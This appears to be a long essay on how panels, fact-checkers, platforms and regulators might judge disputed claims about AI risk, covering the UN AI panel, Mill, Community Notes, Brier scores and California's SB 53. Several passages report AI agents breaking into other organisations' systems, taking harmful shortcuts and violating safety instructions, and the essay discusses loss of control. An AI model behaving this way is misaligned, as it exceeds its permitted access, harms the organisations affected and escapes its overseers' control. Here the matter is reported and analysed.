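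These ratings are illustrative; no panel has issued them. The first rests on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, all used in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The second is lower because qualified people accept that the events happened but dispute the explanation. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. Agents take harmful shortcuts, on this view, when they have a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so careless engineering and the companies' incentives are at fault.

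The rewritten version is much less exciting than the original, but it shows where the argument is. Someone can reject the third statement without denying the first, because establishing the first does little to prove the third.

Readers don't always interpret fixed terms for probability as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people read the terms as less extreme than the official ranges. Their interpretations came closer to those ranges when the numbers appeared beside the words, so a panel on AI could print both.

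### The International AI Safety Report

Two international bodies already assess AI in roughly this way, though neither has the IPCC's institutional structure. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described the project as the international community's first joint effort to build a shared scientific understanding of the subject. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the AI Action Summit in France.

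On the hardest question, whether AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control, that edition reported broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities to do so. Experts disagreed widely about later systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted attention paid to it because the harm would be so severe.

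The 2026 edition again found that experts mostly agreed about what today's systems can do but disagreed about what later ones might do, though the evidence had changed. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a discussion that February in which a moderator asked what was new since 2025. Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight.

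Reporting the split is honest, and it prevents either side from claiming that the report backs its forecast. But "some experts" could mean three people or half the field, so a reader cannot tell whether the sceptics are a fringe, the worriers are, or neither. Including survey results, with their samples and questions, would fix most of this problem.

### The UN panel

The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's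 information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. They are supposed to act in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its mandate is to assess research, excluding research on military AI, so it has no power to rule on what a company or campaigner has said. Members state their "broad" agreement with the report but need not endorse every point.

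The panel wrote that report in three months, with one in-person meeting and more than 60 online. It says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An IPCC author would have had to decide whether "may" meant 1% or 60%, or admit that nobody could say. The panel's examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, but not loss of control, which seems odd given how little anyone can measure about it.

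The panel was more careful in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, about the break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face. As Tucker and colleagues quote it, the brief says that some experts find extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". The brief makes no recommendations. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, says that the panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

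The same press release also includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That claim has no confidence rating, and it is the one a reporter would quote. A panel that states its findings carefully should write its press release with the same care.

Another brief, on what countries need to benefit from AI, had appeared by 20 November, when the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

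### Four claims put to the standard

The method can be tried on a campaigner's claim that most AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction. Because the claim is about what researchers think, the relevant evidence is surveys of them. Expecting something means thinking it more likely than not. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave 5% or less. Even the AI safety leaders who met in February 2026, a group selected for concern about AI risk, gave a median estimate of 25%.

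About 15% of those invited took part in the survey, and no more than half of them gave a figure above 5%. Most of those invited could expect extinction only if more than half of the roughly 85% who did not reply expected it. Nothing in the surveys suggests that they differ so much from those who replied. The claim is false, and a public body could say so without holding any opinion about the danger. It is accurate, and still alarming, to say that a large minority or about half of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance.

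The opposite claim is that no serious scientist thinks extinction is possible. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and there are several. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spent years warning about extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton also takes the risk seriously. A defender of the claim can only reply that they are not serious on this subject, which defines "serious" to exclude anyone who disagrees. To avoid this, the defender would have to say beforehand what makes a scientist serious, such as publications or appointments, and the claim fails under any ordinary criterion.

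So both claims about expert opinion can be checked and are wrong, although nobody can check the risk they refer to. That makes them well suited to an official correction. They are also common, because it is much easier to say that experts agree with you than to argue that they do.

Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade is harder to judge, but some claims about it can be checked. Hubinger did make the forecast, and it is well above the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, so it would be wrong to present it as the consensus of the field. Describing it as a measured result, like the failure rate of an aircraft part, would also mislead people about where the number comes from.

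Hubinger offered his forecast as a personal estimate. To call it false, a panel would need a better estimate that the evidence supports, and the UN panel says there is none. An official who labelled the forecast misinformation because most experts give lower numbers would be counting experts instead of weighing evidence. The same reasoning applies to Jensen Huang's estimate of 0%. A panel can report that the evidence is limited and agreement is low, but it can't call either number false.

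The last claim is that AI is speeding up its own development. This sounds like a question of fact, and much of the evidence exists, although companies hold most of it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes in its preliminary report that AI agents beat human researchers on a set of AI research tasks lasting up to two hours, but were less successful on tasks lasting eight. It adds that these results are already a lower bound because models have since improved. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. That is strong evidence that AI takes part in its own development, which is a weaker claim than that AI is speeding it up.

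There is also decent evidence that progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before that. But the largest cloud companies' capital spending is also on course to rise, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to about $770 billion in 2026, so the faster progress might come from the AI, from the extra spending, or from both.

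Google DeepMind would seem well placed to know whether AI is speeding up the lab's progress, and it has given two answers. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

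The two statements may contradict each other less than they seem to. Things could have changed between October and late November, when the company was releasing models every couple of weeks. Or AI might contribute a lot while overall progress stays steady, because each further improvement takes more work than the last. A graph of steady progress does not show how fast progress would have been without the AI. The company's technical report and the interview with one of its leaders may also have been meant for different audiences.

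A careful panel would split the claim in two. It could say with high confidence that AI does a substantial share of AI development work. It could report medium evidence and low agreement on whether this speeds up progress overall, and name the data that would help, such as a comparison of similar research teams with and without the tools. If a regulator had relied on DeepMind's October report to label the claim false, Kavukcuoglu's interview would have embarrassed it within two months.

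The panel itself identifies the practical obstacle, which is that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and the companies design most of the safety evaluations. The weight of evidence for capability claims therefore depends partly on what the companies have released. A panel with a right to inspect records could judge this fourth claim much better, but that right would not help it judge the third.

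### Who chooses the panel

Every panel has members, and whoever picks them has some control over the answer.

The negotiations over the UN panel suggest that governments understood this. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the developing countries wanted governments to have more of a role in nominating experts, while the richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the technology companies out, but four of the 40 members have their main job at a big American technology firm. The resolution that set up the panel left open how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

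Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Like the motives of AI companies, these ties are a reason to examine the panel's findings more closely, but they don't prove that any finding is wrong.

Other critics focus on the panel's choice of words. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio argues that the panel, in trying to be neutral, engaged in the politics it was supposed to avoid. Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the September brief, asking why the panel chose this incident first and why it wrote about agents that "cheat" rather than companies that failed to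 secure their systems. They think ordinary liability for corporate misconduct already justifies action, without appeal to a disputed story about catastrophe.

These objections are partly right. A panel can steer the public by what it chooses to study, even if it states nothing false. The September brief does contain a reply to Salvaggio, intended or not, since it says the agents' behaviour followed "from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues answer that the rest of the brief does not live up to that statement.

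A less noticed problem is that the authorities overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. When both reports conclude that safeguards are falling behind, an official should not count this as two independent findings.

Defenders of the panel can point to its rules. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and they come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United States and China have two members each, so neither could dominate by numbers. Wide membership leaves fewer seats for experts from the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and is where most people who have built a leading model work. But it also makes the findings harder to dismiss as one country's view.

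A better defence is that the choice of panel members affects some kinds of finding much more than others. Even Tucker and colleagues, who are severe critics, do not deny that the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. A panel of committed sceptics would have had to report the same survey medians for the first of the four claims. The choice of members matters most for forecasts and for what a report emphasises, where a panel has the least justification for declaring anybody wrong.

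### Whether a panel can keep up

IPCC assessments take six to seven years, which would be too slow for AI. Even the UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, was soon out of date. Its example of AI systems violating their safety instructions came from laboratory settings, but later that month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

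The panel has tried to address this by reporting every year and publishing briefs in between. Its members acknowledge what they call an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. The September brief came out about two months after the events it examined ended, which is fast for a committee of 40. By comparison, Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* drew its parallels for scientific consensus from climate science, which has decades of measurements.

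Falling behind the evidence also does less damage to a body that doesn't issue labels. If a panel writes in July that the evidence for some capability is limited, and a new model demonstrates it in September, the July statement is still a fair account of what was known at the time. But if the panel had put a "false" label on a July post claiming that the capability existed, the label would have been wrong.

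Publishing quickly makes the briefs somewhat less reliable, however. Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, while the long IPCC cycles leave time for extensive review. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" with corrections to follow. A court or regulator that cited it as settled science would give it more authority than the panel did.

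## The view that no authority should rule while experts disagree

A scientific panel that publishes assessments but doesn't label other people's claims has already given up most of its power over them. Some philosophers and social scientists would go further. They think no official body should call a claim false while qualified people still dispute it, and that people should sort true claims from false ones through open argument.

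### Mill on acting and silencing

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that anyone who suppresses it assumes they cannot be wrong. Even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth that the prevailing one lacks. If nobody is allowed to challenge a true opinion, people come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, until it loses its meaning.

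The point about partial truth fits AI well. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson reject the UN panel's talk of misaligned agents, but they add that companies left their systems badly secured, a problem the panel underplays. A rule against contradicting the panel would have lost that criticism.

Mill anticipated the objection that governments impose taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may suppress dangerous errors on the same basis. He answered that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to stop anyone from trying. On his view, the freedom to contradict an opinion justifies acting on it. A government can therefore restrict the training of AI models if it believes the warnings, or decline to if it doesn't, without needing to stop anyone from saying it is wrong.

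Officials might also want to suppress a claim because it spreads panic or complacency, whether or not it is true. Mill replied that the usefulness of an opinion is itself "matter of opinion", and that its truth is part of its usefulness. This seems right for AI, since nobody can judge whether a frightening forecast does more harm than good without some view of how frightened people ought to be.

Mill's argument is strong against removing posts and punishing speakers, but weaker against milder measures. An official correction is a form of contradiction, which Mill wanted more of. Labels are harder to judge. Mill noticed that some dissenters keep quiet when the majority abuses them, and an official "false" label could have the same effect even though the post stays up.

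He also admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse. He expected it to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", but only if that bystander hears both sides.

### Consensus and fact-checking as tests

Modern writers have applied Mill's worry to the methods that officials and researchers use to identify misinformation. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-time critic of the way experts and politicians use science, asks who counts as an expert, what counts as a consensus, and how a consensus could change if contradicting it were misinformation. He gives the example of two prominent climate scientists, James Hansen, who thinks the world is warming much faster than the UN climate panel projects, and Michael Mann, who called that view "absolutely absurd". Pielke thinks neither is spreading misinformation, although Hansen would be if the test were agreement with the panel,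 and Mann might be if it were standing in the field.

Even supporters of scientific authority have recognized this difficulty. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the National Academies committee on misinformation first used a working definition close to "information that counters the consensus in science". Its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged that this raised the question of when dissent is legitimate, and the committee later changed the definition.

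Pielke accepts some claims as settled, such as that the Earth is round and that the vast majority of vaccines are safe and effective. He doesn't mind experts saying bluntly what they think, but he objects when they join with powerful institutions to enforce a party line. However, he offers no test for telling a settled question from an open one, which an official would need.

In *What’s wrong with misinformation?*, Martin (2026) applied the same suspicion to misinformation researchers, finding that none of four prominent papers on COVID-19 misinformation discussed who should decide what counts as misinformation. One of the papers surveyed 4,400 people in five countries, using false statements taken from the World Health Organization's "Mythbusters" page. It looked for what makes people "susceptible" to false beliefs but not for what makes them believe true ones, although the same habits,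 such as trusting a familiar source, could explain both.

Four papers are a small sample, and Martin concedes that most of the survey's false statements were close to absurd. A survey about false beliefs also needs some way to decide which answers are correct. The criticism would be much more damaging to a similar study of AI risk, because no institution knows the chance of extinction. Martin ends by suggesting that the concept of misinformation is itself a form of misinformation, but this relies on the sort of standard he has just questioned.

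Fact-checkers have had a similar argument with each other and with their critics. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (Uscinski and Butler, 2013) accuses them of giving a single verdict on statements that contain several facts, and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. A fact-checker who gave one rating to Jacob Coxon's warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" would be doing both.

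Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that fact-checkers' verdicts are highly consistent, and that their work matters as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could produce the same consistency, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and unverifiable claims about the future. Both can be right about different claims. Agreement among fact-checkers is decent evidence about whether a survey's median was 5%, but it would show only that they think alike if the claim were that AI will kill everyone by 2036.

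The philosopher Dan Williams describes a dilemma in defining misinformation in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Misinformation*. If misinformation means clear fabrications, such as the story that the Pope endorsed Donald Trump, it is fairly rare and mostly reaches people who already agree with it. If it also includes true but misleading reports, it is common and influential, but identifying it takes a lot of subjective judgement, and it also appears in the institutions that want to police it. Mounk gives the example of a study that found parts of New York City might become uninhabitable by 2100, which a magazine illustrated with the Empire State Building under water.

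Williams objects to experts and policymakers who base scientific findings or rules on a loose definition of misinformation, but not to ordinary citizens or journalists who use the word loosely. Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation* adds that asking experts to police misinformation presupposes that their own institutions don't have much of it. This matters in practice for AI, because the companies that know most about their models also have the most to gain from how people describe them.

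### Disagreements about values

In *A Closer Look to the Problem of Scientific Misinformation*, de Melo-Martín argues that many disputes that seem to be caused by ignorance are caused by differences in what people care about. In one poll, 77% of Germans called climate change a global emergency, but only 44% fully agreed that each person is responsible for behaving in a climate-friendly way, a gap that more facts about the climate would not close.

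De Melo-Martín, who developed much of this argument with Kristen Intemann in a 2018 book, *The Fight Against Doubt*, points out that treating such disputes as factual gives people a reason to attack the science. If everyone assumes that a finding dictates a policy, opponents of the policy have to deny the finding. Something like this may be happening with AI. A person who opposes a pause in AI development because it would delay medical research could say so, and admit that the risk might be 5%. But if everyone assumes that a 5% risk is enough to require a pause, that person may be tempted to call the risk a hoax.

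The argument against policing dissent is that officials need reliable criteria for recognising bad research before they can prohibit it or keep it out of journals. They lack such criteria where evidence is limited and reasonable people interpret it differently. Scientific communities tend to be conservative about methods and assumptions, so the work they wrongly excluded would probably come from marginalised groups and from people who question the field's practices. Prohibition would also fail to stop the worst offenders, who often have private funding.

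De Melo-Martín objects to relying on unreliable criteria, but still wants people to challenge misinformation where it exists. This objection allows people to correct a misquoted survey.

### When dissent damages inquiry

All of this assumes that dissent helps inquiry or at least does it no harm. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, argue that some dissent makes it harder for scientists to learn anything. They first reject the easy explanation, that such dissent has bad motives. Scientists who want money or fame often do good work, and it is very hard to prove that someone has no interest in the truth. Instead they propose four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if all of these hold:

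1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
3. The research avoids errors that would cost producers, at the price of more errors that would hurt the public.
4. The two kinds of error fall largely on different people.

Studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, show how the conditions work. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to biological harm, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely, which suited the manufacturers. It also broke toxicologists' written standard of using animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. Every study has to balance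 the two errors, so on this account the industry studies are biased because they broke the standard.

Flawed criticism can damage inquiry when it leads to political pressure on researchers. In the climate case, two critics published a flawed attack on the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, which Mann and two colleagues had produced. Climate scientists quickly found the flaws, but a favourable newspaper article kept attention on the attack. In 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives, sent Mann a letter demanding computer code, lists of funders and an account of his work for the UN climate panel. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost research time. Others could see that the same might happen to them if they published similar findings.

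Biddle and Leuschner stress that bad dissent doesn't always waste people's time. Terrible arguments against Einstein don't, because no industry stands to gain from spreading them. Poor research gains political weight only when a network of think tanks and friendly media promotes it.

This is a good reply to the view that officials should stay out. If public bodies say nothing, the bystanders on whom Mill relied will hear mostly from people who can afford to reach them. Mill wrote that truth has a chance only if each side finds advocates who get a hearing. *Contesting Authority to Adjudicate Misinformation* (2025) describes the whole dispute over misinformation as a struggle for authority over the rules of public debate. When public bodies stay silent, some of that authority passes to platform owners and to whoever has the largest audience.

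But the hockey-stick story also supports Mill's view. Its most intimidating act was a letter from a powerful politician who had taken a side in a scientific dispute. The story is a reason for officials to publish what they know, but it does little to justify giving them power over dissenters.

Expert bodies can speak without pretending to be unanimous. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for them to publish minority reports, much as US Supreme Court judges write dissenting opinions. Members of the UN's AI panel need not endorse every point in its report, and readers could see from a signed dissent which points they reject and why.

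### Whether AI sceptics or AI warners meet the conditions

Biddle and Leuschner did not write about AI, but their conditions can be applied to both camps, starting with the sceptics. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe would have severe consequences. Many sceptics in the industry also seem more worried about needless regulation, which would cost their companies money, than about missing a real danger.

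The other two conditions are harder to meet. Toxicologists have a rule about rats, but there is no established standard for estimating the chance of extinction, so Jensen Huang's figure of 0% doesn't violate one. His figure isn't research either. The harms from the two kinds of error also don't fall neatly on different people. Extinction would kill the executives along with everyone else, and needless regulation would also hurt patients waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find. That condition fits smaller harms such as fraud or a cyberattack better, because the company keeps the revenue while other people bear the loss.

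Individual studies could still qualify. For example, a developer might test a model for dangerous abilities using weak prompts and little computing time, contrary to accepted practice, and then advertise that it had found nothing. This would be close to the case of the insensitive rat.

The account applies differently to people who warn of catastrophe. They reject the assumption that AI development is safe enough to continue. Rejecting it wrongly could also do harm, through lost cures and lost growth. But they typically accept large costs to producers to avoid harm to the public, which is the opposite of what the account requires. The account could apply to a company that exaggerates danger to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, as some critics allege happens, but only if the company had also produced research that broke a standard.

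So neither camp as a whole meets the conditions. A more basic problem is that dissent in this sense usually means objecting to a widely held conclusion, and there is no such conclusion about the size of the risk.

Officials should be cautious because the account treats the camps differently. It can condemn research for protecting producers too much, but not for protecting the public too much, so it assumes that the first error is worse. That judgement is reasonable for bisphenol A, but someone who thinks that delaying AI will lead to millions of deaths would not accept it here. The conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so someone who doesn't meet them may still be at fault. A later critique, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argues that severe consequences and hidden agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the core of the problem is skewed science combined with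 effective public dissemination. That version is more even-handed, because a distorted survey of AI researchers that reached millions of people would count whichever side had distorted it.

### Notes that need support from both sides

If no authority sorts good claims from bad ones, some other method is needed. The largest experiment is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes to correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system selects notes that are liked by people who usually disagree with each other, rather than counting votes. X publishes the code and the ratings.

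Each rating becomes a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The core of the program then tries to predict every rating from four terms:

> predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates each person's viewpoint from the pattern of ratings alone, placing people who tend to like the same notes at the same end of a scale. It looks for the values that best fit all the ratings together, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the generosity and helpfulness terms than on the viewpoint terms, so when shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the program attributes their ratings to that. In the standard version, X shows a note to everyone only if it has at least five ratings, scores at least 0.40 for helpfulness, and passes some further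 checks.

In a made-up example, a post says that no serious scientist thinks AI could cause extinction. Note A reads, "Only people paid by the industry still say this." Note B says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both warned of it. A hundred people rate each note as helpful or not helpful. Ninety are worried about AI and have a viewpoint of +1, and ten are sceptics with a viewpoint of −1. Assume the overall average is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous, and ignore the penalties.

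| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 90 worried raters | 90 | 81 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 10 sceptics | 0 | 8 |
| Total out of 100 | 90 | 89 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Shown to everyone? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1 for a worried rater and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 for a sceptic, which matches their actual ratings. Viewpoint explains nearly all of the note's popularity, so its helpfulness falls far short of 0.40. Note B has one fewer supporter but passes because most people on both sides liked it. Adding another thousand worried raters would not make note A pass.

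This avoids Pielke's question of who counts as an expert, since expertise plays no part. But the system measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate note that one side hates will stay hidden. Notes about AI pose a particular problem because the program infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings on every subject. If raters divide mainly between the American left and right, AI sceptics from both parties could get a one-sided note about AI published, and the program would count it as a rare case of agreement.

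The system is also slow and publishes few notes. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and reported that more than 90% never reached the public. The average delay for published notes had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few very late notes can raise the average, so the typical note was probably faster, but a viral post spreads mostly in the first day or two. In July 2025 X began to let AI programs write notes as well, which speeds up the writing. People still have to rate the notes, and on divisive subjects the wait for agreement is harder to shorten.

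On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers with this model in the United States. It had run its fact-checking programme there since 2016, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Under the old programme, Meta reduced the spread of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The new notes carry no such penalty, which should appeal to anyone who shares Mill's worries. But coverage has been thin. In September 2025 Meta's Guy Rosen said users had written about 15,000 notes, of which only 6% had been published, or roughly 900 on platforms with billions of users.

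### Scoring forecasters

Notes suit claims that someone can check today. For forecasts, the obvious alternative to an authority is to score them against what happens. The usual method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and averages the result over many questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

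Suppose two people answer three yes-or-no questions about what AI will do in the next year, and the first two events happen but the third does not. One forecaster gave probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, so the squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.10. The other gave 40%, 20% and 10%, so the squared errors are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.01, which average about 0.34. That is worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are very weak evidence of skill, but a hundred would start to separate skill from luck.

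The score also rewards honesty. A person who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain, and lower scores are better. Overconfidence attracts attention on social media, but it worsens a forecaster's expected score. No official has to decide who is right, and a dissenter with a good record can embarrass a whole profession.

This method doesn't work for a forecast about 2100, partly because of the delay, but also because a single outcome can't show whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. That would take hundreds of repetitions of the same century. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe occurs, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score (0.0001 against 0.01, where lower is better) despite having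 understated the danger tenfold. If a catastrophe does occur, the first forecaster gets the better score, though nobody would be left to calculate it if the catastrophe were extinction.

Short-term questions are a partial substitute if people who are good at predicting the next year of AI are also good at predicting the next 75. Nobody knows whether they are, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters with similar records still disagreed widely about catastrophe.

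Community Notes cannot help with such a forecast either. Raters from both sides might approve a note saying that Evan Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate and that most surveyed experts give lower figures. If they approved one saying that the estimate is wrong, that would show only what the raters believe. A legislature could still ask everyone who testifies about 2100 to also answer questions about the next year, and publish their scores. This would cost little and show which witnesses understand the technology as it is now, and all of them could still argue about the end of the century.

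## The view that courts and regulators should judge only particular statements by companies

Scoring forecasters does not address companies that misdescribe their own products. When an AI developer tells the public that it tests its models in a secure environment, it is describing something it built, not predicting the distant future, and it has the logs needed to check whether the description is true.

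Some people would require companies that build or sell AI to tell the truth about their own systems. Courts and regulators would judge only particular statements by these companies, based on the evidence. They would stay out of the general debate about AI risk, so campaigners, academics and sceptics could say whatever they liked about extinction.

It is reasonable to treat companies differently because they know things that outsiders can't check, and they profit when customers and investors believe them. US constitutional law already makes a similar distinction. In Central Hudson (1980) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, whereas opinions on public affairs get its strongest protection. An advertisement for an AI model is clearly commercial, but a chief executive's essay about the future of humanity is harder to classify, and companies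 often discuss catastrophic risk in such essays.

### Rulings on what AI products can do

Regulators already judge capability claims this way. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The FTC said the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it for much broader use. Workado settled, and the final order in August barred it from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

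The FTC did not have to decide whether AI detectors can ever work or which experts to believe about them. Scientific panels have great difficulty deciding who bears the burden of proof, but the FTC's rules place it on the advertiser, who must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to pick investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

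A regulator could handle some safety claims the same way. If a developer advertised that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with biological weapons, a laboratory could send it a thousand such requests and count the refusals. But no test measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and California has tried to regulate statements about that risk too.

### What California's SB 53 prohibits

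Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk ...". It also forbids such statements about how the developer manages that risk.

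A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A second ban covers false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

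The law's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, sets out. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And the model must do at least one of the following:

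- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, which was more than 800 million deaths. An executive who calls catastrophe "extremely unlikely" while thinking of extinction could therefore mislead people about catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

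The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. An executive who gave a defensible estimate without believing it would fail the good faith condition, and an honest executive who never looked at the test results could fail the reasonableness condition.

Legislators added this exception late. The committee's analysis, prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. The exception is easy to defend on its own, since a law that punished honest mistakes about such an uncertain subject would be hard to comply with. Removing the audits did more damage, because they would have helped to show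 which statements were false.

The attorney general enforces the law, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

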